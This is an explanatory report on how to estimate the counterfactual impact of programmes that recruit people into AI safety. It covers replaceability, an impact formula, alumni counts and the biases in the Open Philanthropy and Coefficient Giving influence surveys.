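# Counterfactual impact of recruitment into AI safety

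## Who recruits for AI safety, and why the counterfactual matters

The counterfactual impact of recruitment into AI safety is the difference a recruiting effort makes to who works in the field, when they start and how much useful work follows, compared with what would have happened without it. AI safety is the attempt to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Many courses, fellowships, student groups and advice services now try to bring people into the field, mostly with charitable funding. The people who run them tend to describe their success by counting the former participants who hold jobs in the field. Some of those participants would have come anyway, and others would have come later or took jobs that somebody else would have filled, so the count can be very different from the counterfactual impact.

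Work in AI safety comes in three broad kinds. Technical researchers try to understand how models work internally (interpretability), test them for dangerous abilities (evaluations), or build safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against them (control). Policy staff in governments, think tanks and AI companies work on laws, standards and international agreements. Support roles cover operations, management, events, communications, grantmaking and recruitment, the last of which people in the field usually call fieldbuilding or capacity-building.

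*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field has only about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 400 in 2022. McAleese listed the organisations he knew of and estimated the staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn and published output, settling on the final number by intuition. His new figures for technical staff in past years were consistently higher than his earlier ones. One reader inferred that he was still missing technical researchers, and that there were perhaps 900 to 1,200 of them. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, and that his newer model counts each organisation's present staff in every year since its founding. At the growth rates he fitted, about 21 per cent a year for technical staff and 30 per cent for non-technical staff, his count would reach about 1,400 in autumn 2026.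 An error of a few hundred people is important when assessing recruitment, because the organisers of a single large course can point to hundreds of alumni in the field.

### How people get in

Few people go straight from hearing about AI risk to a job in AI safety. Roman Ross's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026) splits the path into stages: discovering the subject, starting to care enough to consider working on it, gaining skills, and choosing a job. Here, "programme" means any organised effort that moves people along this path, whether a course, a fellowship, a student group, an event, an advice service or a publication.

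Much early recruitment happens through books, blogs, podcasts and YouTube channels. Asya Bergal, who funds such projects, observes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that a few works have had enormous influence while most reach a small audience. Student groups run discussions and introductory courses on campus, and they give members friends who take the subject seriously. Advice services offer one-on-one conversations about careers. Courses, often online, teach the arguments and the basic techniques. Research fellowships are more selective, and each fellow works on a project with an experienced mentor. Events range from large conferences to weekend retreats. Bergal suspects that programmes and events, especially in person, lead people who have long read about AI risk at a distance to seriously consider changing careers, though she presents this as speculation based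 on anecdotes.

Many people pass through several of these. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance, found a careers website through an online search before university. At Oxford, Brewer argued about AI with friends from the student group for effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good per dollar or hour. Brewer then did two summer fellowships and applied for a job on graduating. Four organisations could each count Brewer as a success. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, Brewer guessed that the Oxford friends had prompted serious attention to AI safety perhaps six months sooner, which led to the first fellowship.

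### The organisations and their money

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. When it announced the new name, it said it had given over $4 billion so far with its founding partner, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which aims to increase the number of talented people working against global catastrophes, these days mostly those that AI might cause.

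Much of that team's money goes to organisations that appear again later in this report. 80,000 Hours gives career advice through guides, a podcast, a job board and individual calls. BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety and helps its students find work in the field. MATS, a research fellowship that Stanford students started as a part-time project, matches promising researchers with senior mentors. Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS before founding Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018, is a more open programme in which volunteers form online teams around research projects, often led by people who are still learning themselves.

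Kairos, founded in 2024, runs SPAR, a remote programme that pairs beginners with research mentors, and supports student groups and workshops. In July 2025, shortly before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy handed Kairos responsibility for funding most university AI safety groups.

Funding has grown quickly. Bergal's team of 11 gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or about $136,000 per person in McAleese's count of the field, although some of the money went to work on other risks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a broader total that includes technical research and security as well as fieldbuilding. That total rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and is forecast to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Other donors are smaller but also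 growing. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

In September 2026 Kairos announced $50 million in funding from Coefficient Giving to cover two years. It had grown from three employees in January to 12. SPAR had just received 6,000 applications for a single round, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 of them. Kairos and the Berkeley research centre Constellation estimate that, across all programmes, about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and only around 300 as fellows in other kinds of work. If they are right, the field will train more research fellows in 2026 than the total number of people McAleese found working in it in 2025.

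### Fifty alumni

Suppose the organisers of a course find that 50 of their former students work in AI safety, and that all 50 do good work. The course may still have added fewer than 50 people to the field, because some of them might have joined it anyway.

The answer depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the course if everything else had been the same. Other courses, books and news about AI could still have drawn people in. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly. Here are three versions of it, each compatible with the same list of 50 names.

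| What the 50 would have done without the course | Never entered | Entered later | Entered at the same time | People added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They had never met the idea and had other careers planned | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Most were already on their way | 5 | 15 | 30 | 5, plus earlier starts for 15 |
| All had places on a similar course | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Three terms describe the people in the table. A new entrant works in AI safety and would never have done so without the programme. A brought-forward entrant would have entered the field anyway, but later. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, seems to be one. He told Bergal that he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, and that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. An unaffected entrant would have started at the same time and done equally good work without the programme.

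The answer can also be zero in the top row, where all 50 are new entrants. If each job they won had a runner-up who would have done it just as well, the course has changed who works in AI safety without adding any work, unless the runners-up found something useful to do in the field instead. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if the person hired had not taken the job.

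The counterfactual impact of recruiting someone probably varies a good deal by type of job. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that some openings attract hundreds of applicants but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, so the second-best candidate is often much weaker than the best. That would make the person hired hard to replace. But Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) found strong pipelines for young technical researchers and a shortage of senior people to mentor them, which suggests that a junior research post would be easier to fill with someone else than a senior one.

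The effect can also be negative. 80,000 Hours points out that recruiters may steer people away from something more valuable, or put off capable people with a poor first impression. It believes these outcomes are much rarer than good ones, but concedes that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

Published counts of alumni also don't show how many people a programme added to the field. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. It estimates that even if the courses made each of those people only around 10 per cent more likely to join, that would equal nearly 100 careers. This is about right, since 1,000 divided by 1.1 is 909, which leaves 91 people who would not otherwise have joined. But the 10 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1 per cent, BlueDot would have added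 about 10 careers, and at 100 per cent it would have added 500. 80,000 Hours mentions other complications, such as alumni who will later leave the field, and still considers 100 a reasonable approximation.

The figure of 1,000 and McAleese's count of 1,100 for the entire field are probably based on different definitions of AI safety, since otherwise BlueDot's alumni would make up most of the field.

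Kairos set a stricter standard for what counts as a job in AI safety and identified around 80 people who had taken one after its programmes. It believes that a large fraction of them did so mainly because of its efforts, since it reaches people early, many of the 80 had no contact with other AI safety programmes, and participants filled in surveys before and after. These are sensible reasons to think Kairos mattered. But people who used only one programme might have found another if that one hadn't existed, and Kairos itself says that it is harder to be sure of this part.

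### What turns on the answer

Funders have the most obvious stake. If the invented course cost $500,000, each added person cost $10,000 in the top row of the table and $100,000 in the middle row, before any allowance for the 15 earlier starts. In the bottom row, the money added nobody. Suppose a second course at the same price has only 20 alumni in the field, but 15 of them would otherwise never have entered. If the middle row is right about the first course, the second added three times as many people, even though a count of alumni would rate it less than half as good.

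The people who choose participants face a similar problem. Suppose the stronger of two applicants has a 90 per cent chance of entering AI safety without the programme and 95 per cent with it, while the weaker would go from 10 per cent to 40. Admitting the stronger applicant adds 0.05 of an entrant on average, and admitting the weaker one adds 0.30. A programme that advertises the share of its alumni who work in the field has an incentive to admit the stronger applicant. That may be the right choice if the stronger applicant's work would be worth more than six times the weaker one's, or if the training would greatly improve it. The selectors cannot tell without estimating what each applicant would do if rejected.

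Some people could either recruit or do the work themselves. Bergal argues that many recent hires at research and policy organisations would have more impact by founding or joining capacity-building organisations, since a recruiter who brings in several others multiplies their own contribution. When she asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs the technical research group Redwood Research, he said that people with that ability should strongly consider it, but that he did not know how many had it. The choice also depends on how many recruits would not have entered the field otherwise. Two years spent running a course is probably worthwhile for a researcher if it adds five people to the field, but if all 50 entrants from the course would have joined anyway, the field loses two years of that researcher's work, less whatever their replacement achieved.

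## Deciding what to measure

A programme's effect on someone's career differs from its effect on the field, and evaluators often measure the first but report it as the second. Estimating the career effect means asking what the person would otherwise have done, whereas the effect on the field depends on what work the field would otherwise have had, and therefore on employers, rival candidates and funding as well as on the person.

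This difference was central to an argument over figures that 80,000 Hours published in 2017. The organisation then counted a "significant plan change" whenever someone reported switching career path because of its advice and expected to do more good as a result. *Annual review December 2017* (2017) records more than 3,200 of these. Staff valued the most important ones in "donor dollars", meaning the extra donations to similar causes that would have done as much good. They allowed for the chance that the person would have changed plans anyway, the good they would have done in their old career, the chance of dropping out, and the lower value of benefits that come later.

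Some of the most valuable career changes involved people taking jobs at effective altruism organisations. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that 80,000 Hours seemed to be comparing each of these people with the same person in an unchanged career. The reader argued that such jobs attract strong competition, and suggested counting only how much better the new hire was than the next-best candidate. 80,000 Hours replied that these organisations were so short of good staff that one more person was very valuable, even allowing for whoever they might have hired instead. The reader accepted that the size of the adjustment was uncertain, but still thought the model should include it.

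The objection is fair, because all four stated allowances concern the person rather than the employer. The dollar values drew heavily on a survey of about 30 leaders in effective altruism, so they may include some allowance for the runner-up, but outsiders cannot tell how large that allowance is.

*‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015) explains why comparing the new hire with the runner-up can also mislead. The employer may find nobody else suitable, or only someone much weaker. And if the runner-up takes a job at another safety organisation that nobody else would have filled, the field gains one more worker, even if the two candidates were equally good. In the same article, 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting a simpler view, which it feared had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs.

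Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 talent programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), combines the two questions into one test. A placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second condition. Thomas-Walters accepts that getting the right person into a job faster is also worth paying for, but considers that a different claim that needs different evidence.

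### Sorting the participants

A programme can also affect people other than new and brought-forward entrants. Some would have entered at the same time without it, but it leads them to do better work or move to a more useful problem. Others lose interest after a bad experience. Each group needs a separate comparison with what would have happened without the programme.

| Group | Without the programme | What to compare |
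|---|---|---|
| New entrants | They would never have entered | Their work in AI safety, and the good they would have done elsewhere |
| Brought-forward entrants | They would have entered later | The actual date of entry, and the date they would have entered |
| Entrants with better or redirected work | They would have entered at the same time and done less useful work | The value of the work they do, and of the work they would have done |
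| Unaffected entrants | They would have entered at the same time and done equally good work | Nothing, once the evaluator has identified them |
| People the programme put off | They would have entered, or stayed | The work the field lost, and whatever they did instead |

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* provides an example of this kind of sorting. BlueDot looked up online each of the 342 people it had admitted to the course, and also ran a survey in January 2024. It found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety. Of the 123, 18 were already doing so when they joined the course. Another 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot judged that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 had wanted to enter and had tentative plans. BlueDot believes the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better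 in them.

The application forms are useful evidence because people filled them in before the course could influence their answers. But a stated plan is a weak guide to what someone would have done. Without the course, some of the 85 might never have acted on their plans, which would make them new entrants. Others might have got the same job at the same time, yet BlueDot counts none of the 85 as unaffected. Some of the 20 could have come across AI safety another way in the following two years.

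MATS asked its former fellows separately whether the programme had caused their work to exist, brought it forward or improved it. According to the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten per cent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, 14 per cent said one to six months, and 8 per cent said it had made the publication much better. These answers are about particular papers. Someone whose paper would not have existed without MATS might still have had a career in the field and written a different one.

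Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, cited most of these figures in a reply to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* He said that the fellowship's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. MATS picks the strongest applicants, many of whom would presumably have entered the field anyway. An evaluator who counted only new entrants would therefore miss most of what MATS is trying to do.

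The organisers of AI Safety Camp commissioned Holton and Yagudin to assess it. Holton and Yagudin counted only new researchers, assuming that established researchers got no benefit after the camp and that the camp did no harm. Of the 24 participants who answered their survey, four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading. If the nudge made some of those eight start a year sooner, the assessment leaves out that benefit. On the other hand, assuming no harm may make the camp look better than it was.

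80,000 Hours did not estimate the harm from negative plan changes in its 2017 table, where it entered three question marks instead of a value. It knew that it had put some people off by rejecting them for coaching. Rejections are now much more common: about 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. If rejection led even 1 per cent of the others to give up AI safety careers they would otherwise have had, the field would lose about 21 people. Nobody knows the true percentage, and a survey of fellows could not measure it.

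### A working formula

Adding these effects together requires a common unit. An entrant-equivalent is one person who enters now, would otherwise never have entered, and displaces no other useful work. The number that a programme adds is roughly:

added entrant-equivalents = N × (p_new + p_sooner × a + p_better × q) × r

- N is the number of participants.
- p_new is the share of participants who are new entrants.
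- p_sooner is the share who are brought-forward entrants.
- p_better is the share whose work in the field became better or more useful.
- a is the value of entering earlier, as a fraction of the value of a new entrant.
- q is the value of the improvement in someone's work, as a fraction of the value of a new entrant.
- r is the replacement factor, the share of an added worker's output that is a net addition to the field after allowing for the people or projects displaced.

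Each share is a fraction of all participants, including those who never work in AI safety. Entrants whom the programme did not affect add nothing to its estimated impact. Someone who starts sooner and also does better work can count towards both p_sooner and p_better, but a new entrant should count only once, because their whole career in the field is already included in the programme's impact.

For example, a software engineer might complete a course and then get a job testing AI models for dangerous abilities. With one participant, N is 1. If the engineer would never have entered the field without the course, p_new is 1, the other shares are 0, and the course has added r entrant-equivalents. If the engineer would have entered two years later, the course has added a × r. If the engineer would have entered at once through an equally good programme, the course has added nothing. If that other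 programme would have been worse preparation, the course has added q × r.

An evaluator will rarely be sure which of these is true, but can assign a probability to each. Suppose that, without the course, the engineer had a 50 per cent chance of never entering the field, a 30 per cent chance of entering two years later and a 20 per cent chance of entering at once through an equally good programme. The expected value added by the course is then (0.5 + 0.3a) × r.

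The same arithmetic applies to the popular argument that recruiting multiplies your impact. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives a simple version, in which you spend a little time getting an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of their career and so almost double your lifetime impact. This is correct if p_new and r are both 1. If the friend would have joined two years later without you, you have added only a × r of a career.

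How much this matters depends on *a*. In 2017, 80,000 Hours roughly compared the 19 years of staff time it had used with the years of other people's careers it had influenced. Counting 30 remaining years for each of its 3,200 plan changes gave 96,000 years, about 5,000 times what it had put in. If it had only brought each change forward by two years, the total would be 6,400 years, or 336 times. The second estimate sets *a* at 2/30, or about 0.07, which assumes that every year of a career is equally valuable. Early years may be worth much more than later ones if transformative AI is coming soon. Even in 2018, donors and researchers typically told 80,000 Hours that getting someone into one of its more senior target positions one to three years sooner was worth over $1 million in extra donations (*80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*).

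If we accept BlueDot's sorting and ignore any improvement in quality, the formula gives (20 + 85a) × r for its course. When a is above about 0.24, most of the effect comes from people who already wanted to work in AI safety.

Using one value of r for everybody is a simplification. Someone who gets better at a job they would have held anyway displaces nobody, so r should be close to 1 for that improvement, even if it is low for a newly trained junior researcher whose employer had several good candidates. Where the jobs are very different, it is better to use a separate r for each group, ideally based on evidence from employers. Holton and Yagudin note that if the field is short of funding, producing more researchers will not advance it. In that case, r could be close to zero even for a programme full of new entrants.

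The formula also leaves out the people a programme discouraged. Many of them never took part, so N does not include them, and an evaluator has to subtract the loss separately.

### One more place, or the whole programme

Dividing the total by N gives the average effect per participant. The effect for the marginal participant, who is the last person admitted or the next one if there were more room, may be quite different. In the 2017 review, 80,000 Hours estimated that all plan changes were worth about $56 million in total, or roughly $17,000 each. But ten people accounted for $35 million of that, and one of them for $20 million. About 97 per cent of the changes were in categories valued at $7,000 or less on average. These figures are 80,000 Hours' own guesses, and its range for the top person ran from $0.7 million to $60 million, but the next plan change would probably have been worth less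 than $17,000.

Someone who works with ML4Good, which trains people in AI safety, raised the same issue in the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. They said that the organisers run the programme, which has about 15 participants, mostly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Another commenter made a similar point, and Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have found a job in the field anyway, so the programme may make the most difference for people near the admission cutoff.

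Whether the strongest few matter most depends partly on a. Suppose the top three would all have entered later without the programme and each do work worth ten times the usual amount, while the other 12 are all new entrants. If r is the same for everyone, the top three add 30a and the others add 12, so the top three matter more if a is above 0.4.

The effect of the whole programme can also differ from the sum of its effects on individuals. If a fellowship has 60 fellows and a similar one elsewhere has ten empty places, each fellow could truthfully say that they would otherwise have gone to the other fellowship. An evaluator who took the 60 answers one at a time would conclude that the programme added nobody. Without the programme, however, 50 of the 60 would have had no fellowship place. Summing individual effects can also overstate the programme's effect, if it draws mentors or staff from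 other fellowships that would have used them well.

An admissions team needs the marginal figure because it chooses between people near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters suggests that evidence from the cutoff can help a team decide whether to accept 70 people instead of 60, but is less useful for judging whether the programme should exist. The number admitted may vary. The ML4Good commenter described a round in which 15 of 100 applicants met a fixed standard and got in, and said the organisers would have taken 25 if 25 had met it. In a programme like that, the marginal participant is whoever would get in if the standard were slightly lower.

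A funder considering a larger grant needs to know what the extra money would buy. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that its past work was worth 9.6 times its total cost, counting what its staff could have achieved elsewhere as part of that cost. Its estimate for the advice it was then expanding was 2.6 times. It thought this was probably too low, because it tends to value plan changes more highly as it learns more about them. Giving What We Can (GWWC), which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, warns that its published multiplier is a historical average and does not measure future or marginal returns.

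Programmes face the same choice when they set their own budgets. 80,000 Hours (2025) launched its own video programme and, in the same period, reduced its spending on digital adverts and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact. It could make these cuts without knowing its overall counterfactual impact.

A funder whose grant keeps a programme running needs to know the effect of the whole programme, compared with the best other use of the money. For AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin compared the cost of creating a new researcher, about $40,000, with the cost of supporting an existing one for a year, about $80,000.

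Founders also need the whole-programme figure, but they should count their own time as well as the money spent. 80,000 Hours had spent $1.9 million by the end of 2017, and estimated that its staff could have produced $3.9 million of value in other work. If it had left out the value of that other work, as it said most similar charities do, its ratio of value to cost would have risen from 9.6 to 29.

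## Asking people in the field what brought them there

To use this formula, an evaluator needs to estimate p_new and p_sooner. One way is to ask people who already do valued work what led them to it. A single survey can cover many programmes, along with the books, friends and parents that also influenced people. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran two large surveys of this kind, in 2020 and 2023.

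Both surveys covered more than AI safety. The 2020 survey was for people doing, or interested in, "longtermist priority work", meaning whatever the funder's staff considered most important for the long-term future. Many of them worked on AI risk, biosecurity, or expanding the effective altruism movement and the communities close to it. The 2023 survey covered work on global catastrophes in general.

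### Choosing and weighting the respondents

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, and whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. It suggested that advisers recommend someone only if they would rather see their second-favourite organisation lose a one-off $150,000 donation than see that person permanently barred from the field. Staff then adjusted the list. Some advisers worked at organisations the survey asked about.

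Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90 per cent) answered. Each could claim $200 for themselves or a charity, a reasonable amount for questions that probably took about three hours.

Advisers also gave each respondent a weight for the likely value of their career, so that two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one with 100. One adviser rated all 217, the others changed the ratings they disagreed with, and staff averaged the results. Most weights were below 100 and a few were far higher. The surveyors stressed how uncertain these guesses were, but their main results hardly changed when they left out the roughly 30 per cent of respondents with the lowest weights.

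The weights favoured people who had been in the field longer, since they'd had more time to do impressive things. The survey also captured less recent influences than its designers had intended. Half the respondents had first encountered the ideas by 2015, and respondents had typically taken two to four years to come to an adviser's attention. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, Claire Zabel, thinks most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018 (*Introduction & Takeaways*).

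### Four ways to count influence

Respondents first briefly described how they had come to their work. They then listed everything since the age of 11 that had increased the good they expected to do, and chose the four most important items. After making these choices, they saw for the first time a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms (a category that included local groups as well as online forums). They rated each one and picked the three that had helped them most. Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four metrics.

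| Metric | What respondents did | Did they see a list? | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Named the four most important influences in their lives | No | Only the largest influences, of any kind |
| Mentions | Wrote freely about anything that had helped | No | Every influence equally, large or small |
| Impact points | Rated each of the 34 items | Yes | Help and harm, according to size |
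| Top influences | Chose three of the items | Yes | Only the largest influences, nearly all from the list |

For impact points, "slightly helped" was worth +1, "helped" +3 and "helped a lot" +10. The three matching answers for things that had hindered people were worth −1, −3 and −10. A respondent could use the +10 answer for at most three items. If someone ticked two boxes for the same item, such as "slightly hindered" and "helped", staff took the average, which in this case is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. An item's share of the total was then:

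share of item i = Σ(w × s_i) ÷ Σ(w × s)

- w is a respondent's weight, or 1 in the unweighted version.
- s_i is the number of points that the respondent gave to item i.
- s is the number of points that the respondent gave to any item. The sum below the line covers every item and every respondent.

The points depend on a judgement about how much more a large influence is worth than a small one. Helping someone slightly earns 1 point and helping someone a lot earns 10, so a group that slightly helped 20 people gets the same 20 points as a group that helped two people a lot. If helping someone a lot earned 30 points, the second group would get 60 and look three times as influential as the first.

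None of the four metrics estimates the number of new entrants. Someone who would have entered the field anyway can still give a programme 10 points for making them much better at their job. That benefit may be real, but it belongs under p_better in the formula.

### What people named

The 217 respondents listed 867 top factors, of which about 45 to 50 per cent clearly related to effective altruism and adjacent ideas. These included books, friendships and general answers such as "EA community", so the category is much broader than recruitment programmes. The other factors included a supportive family and an open mind.

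Among the 34 listed items, organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit, written works 20 to 30 per cent, and discussion platforms 10 to 20 per cent. Only the top-factor metric allows a comparison that also counts direct contact with particular people. On that metric, organisations received roughly 40 per cent, individuals 30, written works 15, and groups and forums 10. A few individuals seemed to have had as much influence as whole organisations, just by giving advice or introducing people to each other.

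Seven items did well however the surveyors counted:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, mainly because of its conferences
- local and university effective altruism groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford
- the writing of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*
- the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk
- the writing of the ethicist Peter Singer

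OpenAI scored much better when the surveyors used the weights, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. The survey took place before a number of them left and formed Anthropic. Their answers show that a job can matter a great deal to someone's career, but we can learn little from them about recruitment.

Respondents mentioned 66 groups. Open Philanthropy found that those at four universities, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received 44 per cent of all the points given to groups, or 53 per cent with the weights. A new group at another leading university might not do as well. The four had existed for longer than many others, and a fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited. Some of these said that organising the group had made them more involved, an experience few ordinary members have.

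The surveyors had thought it plausible beforehand that a few efforts were more than 100 times as influential as the rest, but they concluded that the distribution was much flatter. The highest-scoring items on the list got about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest-scoring, and none got more than 10 per cent of the total.

This is useful evidence against extreme claims for any one programme, but the method made a hundredfold gap hard to find. A conversation that changed someone's entire life scores 10, the same as a course that helped them a lot. The surveyors also listed only items they already expected to matter. On the top-factor metric, fewer than 16 people named the item in third place, so anything that even one person named was within a factor of 16 of it. The results don't account for size or cost either. A funder would care if two efforts had equal points but one had a hundredth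 of the other's budget.

### The 2023 survey

Coefficient Giving's second survey had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations as well as promising people early in their careers. They too named their top four influences without seeing a list. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding.

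| Influence | Respondents who put it in their top four | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

The 45 to 50 per cent from 2020 and the 60 per cent from 2023 are not evidence of growth, because the first is a share of all the factors people listed and the second is a share of people. If everyone in 2023 had named four influences, and 60 per cent of them had named exactly one funded programme, those programmes would have made up only 15 per cent of the influences named.

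The low numbers for MATS and the online course are also easy to misread, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just getting started. University groups had nearly 14 times as many mentions, but there were many of them and some had been running for years. Bergal advises against treating the results as up to date, but she still relied on the 2020 and 2023 surveys when she made her case in 2026. Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published a newer one.

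Bergal also warns that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building. Others tend to leave out this caveat when they repeat the figure. For example, 80,000 Hours writes in its career guide that over 60 per cent of several hundred people "in the field" named a particular fieldbuilding project among the main influences on their choice of career. It doesn't mention that some of them were found through the organisations whose influence was being measured, or that others did not yet work in the field.

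### Would they have come anyway?

Two hypothetical universities each have 500 students who are curious about AI risk. The first has a student group, and ten of its members later work in AI safety and rank the group among their top four influences. If ten students from the second university also enter the field, through podcasts and online courses, the group probably added nobody. If only two do, it probably added about eight people. The ten former members would give the same answers in both cases, so their answers can't show how many people the group added.

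Both surveys started from people who had already succeeded or looked likely to. They left out almost everyone who went to the same groups and then did something else, and they did not compare respondents with similar people who had never gone. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 data are mostly about success stories. This also makes the survey a poor way to look for harm. Negative ratings made up less than 10 per cent of the points for all but a few of the 34 items, but anyone a group had put off completely would never have received an invitation.

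The 60 per cent is roughly an upper limit on the share of people who needed a funded programme, since those who didn't name one probably didn't need one. The true share could still be higher, because people forget what influenced them and had only four places to list it. Someone might never have gone to their first meeting without a poster they have long forgotten, and now credit the friends they met there.

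In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy noticed that 13 of the 217 respondents had come across two sets of ideas separately and only later discovered that they were connected. Often these were the ideas of effective altruism and of the "rationality" community, which is concerned with clearer thinking. If either source had been missing, these 13 might well have entered the field through the other. The survey did not ask about this, so the true number is probably higher.

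Evidence from outside AI safety suggests that participants are often poor judges of how much a programme helped them. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) used data from three randomised experiments on American employment programmes. They estimated how much each programme had helped different participants, then checked whether the people it had helped more also rated it as more helpful. They found essentially no relationship in two experiments and a modest one in the third, which they suspect was due to a better-worded question.

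Smith and colleagues found that people's answers did correlate with other things, such as how much help they had received and how well they were doing afterwards. The pattern was clearest in the experiment with the most detailed data. If people in AI safety reason in the same way, those with good jobs will tend to credit the programmes they attended, whether or not the programmes made a difference. A survey of successful people would then exaggerate the effect of almost everything it listed.

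Trainees in an employment programme are not very similar to AI researchers, and there is some evidence that people can sometimes judge how a programme affected them. Jakiela and her co-authors studied cash grants and training for young people in Africa, and found that participants had "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how these affected their choice of occupation. Choice of occupation is closer to what an evaluator of AI safety recruitment wants to know about. But an evaluator shouldn't assume that people's answers are accurate without checking.

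Hindsight can also make a programme look less important than it was. Respondents in 2020 typically wished they had heard the ideas about four years sooner, and Open Philanthropy warned that people may remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to those ideas than they were. Someone who wrongly believes they were always going to work on AI safety will give too little credit to whoever persuaded them.

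### How the answers change with the question

Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second on the two metrics based on the list, but 13th or 15th on the two open-ended metrics. Local groups ranked first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, on the open-ended metrics, but fourth or seventh on the list-based ones.

This could have several explanations. People who see an organisation's name may answer the easier question of whether they like it. Respondents may also have credited Open Philanthropy for its grants to other items on the list. They knew it would see who gave which answers, and many must have hoped for a grant from it or worked for someone who did. Open Philanthropy suggested mostly ignoring its own ranking. But a list can also remind people of something important they had forgotten, and the surveyors could not say which kind of question was more accurate overall. Respondents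 also had a hint on the open-ended questions, because they knew what the survey was about.

The surveyors also checked 50 respondents' answers for consistency. Respondents had first named the four greatest influences in their life, then picked their top three from a list. If one of someone's four influences was on the list, it should have been in their top three unless others of the four had filled the places. About 20 per cent of the 50 instead left out such an item and picked one they had not named earlier. The surveyors attributed this to the difficulty of the questions and to respondents being "humans filling out very long web forms".

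Who receives the survey matters at least as much as its wording. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022, 61 per cent said it had influenced their careers more than any other resource connected with effective altruism. It had advertised the survey in its own newsletter and podcast, and emailed people it had advised and people who had told its staff that it helped them get a job. A year later, only 20 per cent of Coefficient Giving's respondents put 80,000 Hours in their top four. The questions were different, but a gap that large is probably due in good part to how each organisation found its respondents.

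A survey that anyone can take is also slanted. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was open to the whole effective altruism movement, 32 per cent said that GiveWell was among the things that had most increased their ability to do good. GiveWell mainly recommends global health charities, so it is not surprising that it wasn't a leading influence in Open Philanthropy's invited sample. The invited sample is more relevant to AI safety, although it is about a tenth of the size.

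Open Philanthropy defends the 2020 survey by pointing to its high response rate. This is a good answer to the worry that people who felt close to effective altruism were more likely to reply. If half the respondents gave a certain answer, the share among everyone invited must lie between 45 and 55 per cent, whatever the 25 who did not reply would have said. But a high response rate doesn't address the choice of whom to invite. The surveyors expected that they had missed many people who were doing valuable work but whom their advisers did not know.

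They also did not claim to have found the right metric. They recommended giving all four about equal weight and being somewhat suspicious of the results, which depended on how the survey question was phrased. Rose describes the findings as one input to grantmaking among many. Rose responds to the concern about small numbers by saying that people with such promising careers are rare, so it is worth knowing about something that meaningfully affected even five of them.

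Bergal writes that her team tries to correct for some of the biases in the 2023 survey when using its data.

### Questions closer to the counterfactual

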